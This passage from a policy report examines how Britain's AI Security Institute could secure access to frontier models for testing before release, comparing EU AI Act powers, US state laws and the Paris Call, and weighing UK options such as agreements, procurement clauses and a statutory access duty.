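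These projects could make Britain less dependent on American AI, but they wouldn't give AISI access to an American model. Owning a data centre doesn't include a right to examine the models that run in it. British hospitals, banks and criminals would probably go on using American models even if a British one existed, so AISI would still need to test the American ones. A strong British model might help indirectly, because Britain could offer the United States an early look at it in exchange for an early look at an American model.

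### What Britain can offer in return

For now, Britain's main offer to developers is AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. AISI gives developers expert testing and a chance to fix weaknesses before criminals find them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Developers can also cite its work as outside support for their safety claims, as Anthropic did when it protested against the June directive.

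The White House needs AISI less than the developers do, because it can call on CAISI and the NSA. But CAISI's budget is much smaller than AISI's, and the two institutes have tested models together before. AISI may also find a weakness that American testers miss, which the developer can then fix for both American and British users.

The reports of the October reversal don't mention any concession by Britain. Ministers may have persuaded the White House that AISI's testing was useful to both countries, or offered something in private. Britain has little to threaten with, since refusing to test American models would mainly hurt Britain. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to see those models, but a developer might then face conflicting orders from London and Washington.

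## What access does the law require elsewhere?

The European Union can already order a developer to provide access to a model and fine the developer if it refuses, so Parliament would be following the EU if it gave AISI a legal right to examine models. Three American states have also passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. None of these laws clearly allows a public body to test a model before its release, which is the access AISI lost in September.

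### The EU's power to demand documents

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies and would normally begin by asking for documents. Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep on how they trained and tested a model, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis, purpose and deadline for each request, according to its *Article 91*.

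A company that ignores the request, or sends incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. But documents mainly cover what the company thought to test, so the AI Office would learn little from them about prompts the company never tried.

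### The EU's power to examine the model

Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either when the documents aren't enough to show whether a company is complying or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 92* doesn't require an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts before a risk investigation, although an alert is the obvious trigger. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

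The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would not be enough, since nobody can run a model without its weights. In July 2026 the Commission adopted more detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which list what it may ask for:

- access through an API
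- internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it

The Commission can demand as much access as the company gives its own employees. Anthropic gave six METR staff something close to that in October, but it did so voluntarily. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model's answers, so a company can't comply by supplying a model that is too slow to test properly. In the scheme Charnock and colleagues proposed, all this would be AL3, the deepest level.

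The rules don't mention helpful-only models. If a company's employees already use one, the Commission could presumably ask for it. It is much less clear that the Commission could make a company train one specially.

The July rules protect both sides' secrets. The Commission can make a company switch off any logging of its tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, which should help keep the questions secret. Outside experts who test on the Commission's behalf must keep the company's secrets and maintain proper security. The rules leave open whether the Commission would take a copy of the weights or work with them on the company's premises. The Commission must specify the technical means in each decision, so it could choose an on-site visit or a secure enclave.

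The company doesn't choose the experts, though it can object to them in writing. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for experienced evaluators like METR, which has worked with several of the companies it might have to examine. Such contracts don't automatically rule an expert out. If they did, the Commission might struggle to find experts who can test frontier models.

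Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

Article 91 and the power to evaluate models under Article 92 both became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* and *Article 92*. The detailed rules on access followed on 10 August. It is unclear whether the Commission has used either power since. Neither Article 92 nor the July rules requires it to announce a request, so the public might not hear about one.

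### Does the EU power cover unreleased models?

The EU's AI Act probably does not require developers to give the government access to a model before release, or at least not clearly. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its next model until the day it launches.

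One provision in the July rules hints otherwise: in an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures against a company, including stopping it from making a model available on the market. This power would be most useful before a launch. But the Commission can use it only if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, and such an order would not give the Commission a right to test the model.

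The procedure would also be slow for routine testing before release. Before testing can start, the AI Office has to establish grounds, consult the AI Board and set a deadline for access. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so the Commission could easily finish examining one model after its successor had come out.

### The EU code and the word "appropriate"

The EU's separate *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, does cover testing before release. It sets out how companies can show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

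The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model as part of the risk assessment they complete before release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. It must then justify the omission in a report to the AI Office.

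The code calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access. The vague wording is partly sensible, because different tests need different access and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But a developer could offer an API and a helpful-only model and call that appropriate, while the tester thinks the same question needs fine-tuning or access to activations. The code lists these deeper kinds of access as possibilities without specifying which tests require them. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels largely to fill this gap.

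The July rules for the Commission's own evaluations also require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but the Commission decides what is appropriate and writes it into a binding order. Under the code, the developer decides first, and the AI Office can only challenge the decision afterwards. An evaluator who thinks the access is inadequate can complain or withdraw but can't demand more.

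### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and control catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

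Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Campaigners had pushed for audits, but neither law adopted the idea, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Neither law gives outside testers a right to use a model.

Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York expressly bars private lawsuits for breaches of its law. California has no such bar, and it lets employees sue a company that punishes them for raising safety concerns. That right could indirectly help outside testers.

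### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315, in 2026. Much of it is similar to the other two, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its requirement for independent audits unique. Every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and counts a company as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

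Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks the company rather than the model. The audit must establish whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and set up adequate internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a company that carefully follows a weak framework.

The framework must cover how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the company can be fined for not following it. If OpenAI promised in its framework that outsiders would test every new model for four weeks before release, the auditor could check whether they had, and the state could seek a fine if they hadn't. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

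For the audit, the company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything it publishes under the law. The law doesn't define "materials", and the clause doesn't mention APIs, weights or any other technical means of access. So if an auditor argued that checking a safety test means running it again on the model, the company would have a decent argument that its records are enough.

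Companies get strong protection for their secrets. They can require the auditor to read documents on company premises, and can restrict note-taking and the copying or removal of documents. An auditor working under all these limits may find it hard to write the report, which must describe the methods, the evidence and any serious failures to comply.

The auditor faces stricter financial rules than most model testers do. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

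Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. No state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to DLA Piper (2026). However, the law exempts unredacted reports held by those two offices from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected the offices to obtain some. A company that doesn't have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations.

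Two smaller provisions concern unreleased models. Large developers must send the emergency management agency regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state may therefore learn of a danger before the public can use the model, but only through the company's summary. The law also doesn't count giving a model to an outsider for evaluation as deployment, so a company can allow early testing without publishing the report required when it releases a model.

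### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers that signed it agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outside evaluators no access could claim that refusing them is consistent with its existing practices.

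Britain signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, apparently too late for the first list of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries, without the UK, but noted that others could still join. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham joined the call and offered AISI's expertise, but doesn't mention signing anything.

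*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google and Meta did not. The United States didn't sign either, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks force. It has no penalties, and developers can still refuse AISI any access they could refuse before.

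The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, supported by independent evaluation. That promise depends on a country having such standards, and Britain has not written any for frontier models into law. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had already gone further in September by calling for mandatory testing, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Paris text cites that call but doesn't repeat the demand.

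### Who can insist on testing before release?

None of these arrangements gives a public body a clear right to test a model before release. The European Commission comes closest. It has broad powers over models on the EU market, but its claim to examine them earlier is doubtful. The EU code provides for outside testing before release, but the developer picks the tester, who need not work for a government. The three state laws and the Paris Call give public bodies no right to test a model at any stage. The US federal government tests unreleased models only by agreement.

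| | Who gets access | To what | When | Protection for secrets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, then the model, including weights and hosting computers | Once the model is on the EU market; earlier is doubtful | Duties of secrecy and security; the Commission can have logging switched off | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
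| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer chooses | "Appropriate" access to the model | Before release, with exceptions | Agreed between developer and evaluator | None of its own, but the Act's fines cover the underlying duties |
| California and New York | No outside tester | Published frameworks and reports | At release, after incidents and when the framework changes | Companies can redact what they publish | $1 million for a first violation |
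| Illinois | An auditor the developer hires | "All materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | Every year from 2028 | Reading on site, limits on notes and copies, redaction | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Paris Call | Qualified independent evaluators | Not specified | "Where appropriate" | Not specified | None |

AISI can't use the EU's powers because Britain is outside the EU. If the Commission found something alarming in an American model, it would need a confidentiality arrangement with Britain before it could share the company's secrets.

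## How could the UK put the priority into practice?

The British government could seek better access through agreements with developers, guidelines, public contracts, legal protection for testers, or a law that compels developers to cooperate. Labour promised binding rules in 2024. By December 2026 ministers had not introduced an AI bill, and the business secretary was arguing against one.

### From Labour's pledge to December 2026

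In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That September, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited press reports of a narrow bill that would have turned developers' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. The bill would also have made AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day.

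That bill never reached Parliament. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme, included 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026*. The bill closest to AI regulation was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, became more open to a law as the year went on. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that AISI had unparalleled access and that he had "seen no reason" to reform its design. In early March, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reported his view that AISI needed no more statutory powers, because the government could regulate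 quickly if things went wrong.

In July the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard pressed Narayan on the point at a Business and Trade Committee session (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Narayan said Britain had won its "very tenuous" access through "capability, not statute", and that he knew of no country outside the United States with a legal right to test models before release. He did not rule out a law, but wanted evidence that it would work better than the current system. On 3 August, after the summer's security incidents, he told Sandle, a Reuters reporter, that ministers would look at regulation if it became the right way to protect the public.

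The White House then requested that new models be withheld from AISI. Four days after the news broke, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported Narayan as saying that testing was not enough. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But he didn't say that access made legislation necessary, and days earlier *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

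### A possible power in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may give ministers some of these powers without a separate AI law. It sets security duties for essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, and for some of their suppliers. In February the government called the bill "technology-agnostic" and directed MPs worried about AI to AISI, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. In August Baroness Kidron was still trying to find out whether one of the bill's definitions covered chatbots, through an amendment published in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

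Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with a consultation and more detailed regulations to follow.

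In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment far more broadly. If an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to run tests and penalise it for refusing. Smith objects that Parliament would have only one real chance to debate this, on 26 October.

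If Smith is right, ministers have drafted a form of access power. But it would apply to developers through the British services that use their models, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a model that no British service uses yet. MPs evidently didn't think the amendment was enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules. The committee wants the government to close all ten, including the lack of any power to halt a release.

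### The business secretary's objection

The Burnham government has since put diplomacy first, and wants international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Speaking on the BBC on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

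Reynolds is right that Britain depends on foreign models, but it's much less clear how many of them a testing law would drive away. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Developers held back releases in Britain even though it has no AI law. The EU has a far-reaching one, so the four-point difference gives a very rough idea of how many releases such a law would delay or block, though some of the difference probably comes from other EU rules.

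### Five routes compared

The times and costs here are rough judgements, not official estimates.

| Route | Cost to government | Time to take effect | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer agreements with developers | Staff and legal time | Months | The developer can walk away, or its own government can overrule it |
| Guidelines from the assurance consortium | Small | Mid-2027 at the earliest | Nobody has to follow them |
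| Conditions in public contracts | Staff time, perhaps higher prices | About a year, as contracts come up for renewal | They cover only what the government buys |
| Legal protection for authorised testers | Vetting and supervision | One to two years if it needs a new Act | A tester may have permission but no model |
| Power to compel access | Tens of millions of pounds a year with a new regulator | 2028 or later through a new bill | Britain may struggle to enforce it abroad |

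AISI could start with agreements, because it already has them with the main developers. The Cabinet Office would write a standard list of terms, negotiate it with each company and publish everything except the commercial details. Parliament could then at least see what AISI had a right to expect.

In July Maynard complained that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a compressed testing period. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated the models and offered to show the committee the details. Both may be right, since a tester can do a lot of work and still run out of time. A better agreement would specify a minimum number of days for testing, including some with the final version. It could also require a company to tell AISI promptly if another government asks it to withhold a model, unless the law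 forbids the company from doing so.

The agreement would still depend on the company's goodwill. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie expects that goodwill to weaken as models become more dangerous. Companies currently get a useful free service from AISI, but a written warning of a new danger could later help someone sue them for negligence.

The consortium has to finish its map of what assurance firms need, agree guidelines with the people who will use them, and persuade companies to adopt them. This work costs little, but on their own the guidelines will mostly help companies that are already willing. They would matter more if a minister copied them into public contracts or regulations, which would also save officials from drawing up a list of required information from scratch.

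**Public contracts.** A department could refuse to buy an AI product unless the supplier lets AISI or an approved firm test it and retest it after major updates. This should not require a new Act. Officials would draft a standard clause, decide which contracts are risky enough to need it, and train buyers to use it. eWeek suggests that buyers of AI agents ask what permissions the agent has, what limits its outside connections, and which of its actions need human approval.

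Somebody would have to make departments use the clause. Narayan told the human rights committee in February that the Government Digital Service sets common standards for AI across government. But when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked what powers it had to enforce them, he had to offer to write to her with the answer. The clause would also have to be proportionate, since a contract for software that drafts letters could hardly justify a demand for a model's weights.

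The more a company wants government business, the more leverage procurement gives Britain over it. In October the government announced that it would extend its use of frontier AI in cyber defence, after pilots that helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. More spending makes the government a more important customer, but also makes it harder for the government to stop using a supplier. The government also normally buys models after their release, so procurement does little to help AISI test them early.

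### Permission to test for illegal images

The law sometimes hinders testing. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in Britain, so a tester who checks whether an image generator will produce one risks committing that crime if it does.

In November 2025 the government proposed an exception through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material under safeguards. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Osborne Clarke's summary of its AI provisions doesn't mention the testing scheme, and it is unclear whether ministers have brought the scheme into force or authorised anyone.

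The summary describes a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child abuse images, which applies to companies as well as individuals. This makes an exception for testers more useful, because a tester who fine-tuned an ordinary image model to see how easily an abuser could do the same might otherwise create an illegal tool.

Parliament could pass a law letting a minister or regulator approve named testers of frontier models, set security rules for them and give them a defence against prosecution under the Computer Misuse Act for approved work. Academics who now fear legal action would benefit most. The defence wouldn't stop a developer from closing a tester's account or suing over its terms of service, so the law would need to cover those separately.

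The scheme is a weaker precedent for access than it first looks, because it only removes a legal obstacle for testers who already have a model or whose developer has invited them in. When ministers announced it, the NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 because it did not have the model, and authorisation from a British minister would not have provided it.

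### A regulator, or a stronger AISI?

According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute's July report calls for a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when somebody identifies a harm. The regulator would have the power to act on AISI's findings.

The Tony Blair Institute argued in a 2024 paper, written with people from industry, universities and civil society, that AISI should stay out of regulation. It wanted Parliament to give AISI its own legal status, with limited political control, and have it develop tests, help set standards and support outside assessors. Its main argument was that companies trust and cooperate with AISI because it is a technical body, and would become more guarded if it could punish them.

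The paper's model is the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner. As a warning, the paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it says was less effective because the government never kept its promise to make the centre independent.

These proposals are compatible in principle, since the regulator doesn't have to be AISI. But each looks weaker when compared with the other. Anthropic's openness with testers in 2025 supports the Tony Blair Institute's argument about trust. A company under a legal order would probably provide little beyond what the order listed.

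Trust did not get AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, though, and it can't settle a dispute when AISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees. The Tony Blair Institute was also writing in 2024, when it reasonably judged that frontier models posed only limited cyber, biological and national security risks. That view is hard to hold now that a model has taken over a simulated company network from start to finish.

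The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would be hard to staff, because a regulator that can order tests needs people who can run them. If it relies on AISI, developers may start to see AISI as part of the regulator and share less information with it. If it hires its own testers, it will compete with AISI for the same small group of people while offering public-sector salaries. A regulator with even half of AISI's budget would cost about £30 million a year.

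Ritchie proposes separating the two bodies and strictly limiting what they share, as AISI already does with existing regulators. But if the limits are too strict, AISI could find a serious danger and be unable to tell the one body with the power to act. The Tony Blair Institute faces the same difficulty, because it wants AISI to keep developers' trust while passing relevant information to regulators.

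A possible compromise is to let AISI keep its routine findings confidential but require it to report any that cross a threshold fixed in advance. Developers would at least know what would trigger a report. They might still become less open as a model approached the threshold, when AISI would most need their help.

The 2024 paper mentions the quicker option of giving a secretary of state interim powers and deciding on a regulator later. That would save the cost of a new body, but it would give the powers to a politician who may also be seeking investment from the same AI companies or a favour from the US government.

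Neither version would be fast. MPs were examining the cyber bill in committee in February 2026, and ministers were still adding clauses to it in late October. An access bill would have to wait for a place in the government's programme and go through the same stages, and it would then need regulations. Narayan's claim in March that the government could regulate quickly looks optimistic unless ministers use the cyber bill or an emergency law.

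### The terms of an access duty

A law that only said "developers must give AISI appropriate access" would leave all the difficult questions for later. The following is one way to answer them.

| Question | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Which companies and models? | Models above a set level of training compute or measured capability, from companies with large revenues |
| What triggers the duty? | The first planned release to anyone outside the company, in any country, if the company does business in Britain |
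| What must it provide? | The final model, versions without refusals or filters, the full chain of thought, and the usual tools and scaffold |
| Can AISI ask for more? | Yes, including fine-tuning or access to activations, if it explains in writing why the test needs it |
| For how long? | At least 20 business days, including at least five with the final version |
| Who can see the results? | AISI, the developer and the regulator, with a public summary |
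| What if they disagree? | An independent adjudicator decides within five business days, and testing continues with the access already agreed |
| What if the company refuses? | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The Tony Blair Institute recommends keeping most of these details, including thresholds and model access, out of the Act because they go out of date quickly. Parliament would create the duty, the safeguards and the maximum penalty. Ministers or a regulator would then set the numbers and update them after consulting AISI. This is sensible, but it means MPs would vote for the power without knowing exactly what it would require.

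Setting the scope is difficult because nobody knows exactly how capable a model is until after the tests. Training compute is easier to measure beforehand, as in the Illinois law, but a smaller model can sometimes match an older, larger one. Using both measures would cover more models. The revenue test would spare start-ups and universities, which the 2024 paper also proposed to exempt at first.

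Companies can sell one set of weights as several products with different safeguards, so the duty should cover the weights and each set of safeguards. Otherwise, a company could submit only its safest product for testing. eWeek adds that the rules must say whether testers examine only the base model or also an agent with tools, login details and network access. A test without the agent would miss much of the cyber risk that worries AISI most.

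The 20 business days follow the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed. AISI could spend most of that time on a near-final model. An exemption for small updates would spare companies a four-week test every time they fix a fault.

Confidentiality has to protect both developers and AISI. Developers would need AISI to keep their secrets, exempt them from freedom of information requests and limit what it passes to other governments. The government is proposing similar limits in the cyber bill, which would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. AISI would need a ban on developers recording its test questions or training on them.

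The maximum fine matters because companies would treat a small one as a cost of launching early. A maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company that turns over $10 billion, compared with the $1 million that Illinois can charge for a first violation. A fine that large would also give the company a reason to consider leaving a market the size of Britain's.

The duty would not give AISI the power to stop a release. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan told MPs in July. AISI might find a grave danger in its 20 days, and the developer could still launch the model unless Parliament also gave somebody the power to delay it. That power would be far more contentious than a right to test, and the government could introduce the right to test first.

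### Would the duty have worked for Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to a set of American organisations, so a duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. The White House also wanted to review new models before AISI did.

The wider duty set out above would have applied, because Anthropic does business in Britain and was releasing the model to outside organisations. Fable 5.1, released to the public the same day, has the same weights. Even a narrower law could therefore have covered those weights through the public product, and given AISI a claim to a version with fewer safeguards.

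If, as reported, the White House made a request rather than an order, Anthropic would have had a legal duty in Britain and no conflicting legal duty in the US. It could have told the White House that it had to comply with British law, and AISI might have had the model by 1 September.

But the White House could have replaced its request with an export control, as it had in June with Mythos 5. Anthropic would then have had to break either American or British law. The company, its computers and most of its staff are in the United States, so it would almost certainly have followed American law. Britain could have fined Anthropic or blocked Fable 5.1, but a block would have penalised British customers for the American government's decision.

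A British law could therefore have secured a clear demand, a deadline and an official reason for any refusal. It could have made it harder for Anthropic to refuse informally, and it might have helped a company that wanted to cooperate but didn't want to annoy the White House. But it could not have given the UK access to the model if the US government objected.

It could even have backfired. The real restriction was informal, and the White House soon dropped it. An export control might have lasted longer, since officials would have had to admit a mistake to lift it. To lower this risk, the law could excuse a company that shows a foreign order forbids it to share a model, as long as the company applies for permission and gives AISI access as soon as it can. An informal request, such as a phone call, should not be enough to excuse a company.

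This case is also the best argument against relying on Reynolds's warning. He fears that Britain could lose access to new models if it passes a law, but AISI lost access to one without any such law. Ritchie thinks national rules would strengthen Britain's position in later negotiations. That might be true if Britain matched its duty to the EU's, so that companies faced one set of demands from a much larger market. Britain would have less bargaining power if it acted alone.

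### How could private assurance firms get in?

A duty to give AISI access to models would not directly help a firm that wants to check a hospital's AI system. Firms could get more access to the models in three ways, and they would probably need some of all three.

Accreditation would help developers decide which firms to trust. UKAS could check a firm's methods, independence and security once, so that each developer wouldn't have to repeat the whole process. Firms would pay for their own checks, which would favour large firms. Accreditation would probably take years to set up, since the government chose to work on the skills of individual professionals first. OpenAI or Anthropic could still decline to work with an accredited firm.

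The government could use its own purchasing to make accreditation more valuable to testing firms. The Tony Blair Institute suggested advance market commitments for AI assurance, in which the government promises to buy a service before it fully exists so that firms can afford to develop it. Departments could pay accredited firms to test the AI products they use, and their contracts could require suppliers to give those firms access. This would cover only government suppliers, but the larger ones could then offer the same procedure for giving testers access to their other customers.

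A shared facility would help with secrecy. AISI or the National Physical Laboratory could run a secure site, or enclaves, where accredited firms book time to test a model they can't copy. Each developer would have to connect its systems only once. The Tony Blair Institute proposed something similar for regulators, which could use the access, tools and infrastructure AISI has built. Including private firms would be harder, because they would make money from access that developers gave to a public body for public safety. Developers would have to agree to this, and after the July incident they would want proof that the site was secure. Enclaves would also have to work at a much larger scale than in the trials so far.

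The cheapest option is for firms to rely on AISI's results. AISI could publish a short record for each model with the version tested, the dates, the tools and token budget, the risks covered and the main things left untested. A firm could use the record to avoid repeating AISI's work and to find the gaps. But some of AISI's agreements with developers might prevent it from publishing even this.

More help may be coming. In October the Cabinet Office promised to set out support for AI verification "in the coming months". It describes verification as checking whether claims about how companies develop and test AI stand up to scrutiny. It didn't say whether the support would include access to models.

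Firms may not need very deep access for ordinary assurance work. The firm checking the hospital's AI system mainly needs to know when the developer has changed the model, and roughly what has changed. If developers had a duty to notify business customers of significant changes, the firm would know when to rerun its tests. This duty would be much easier to draft than a right to inspect weights.
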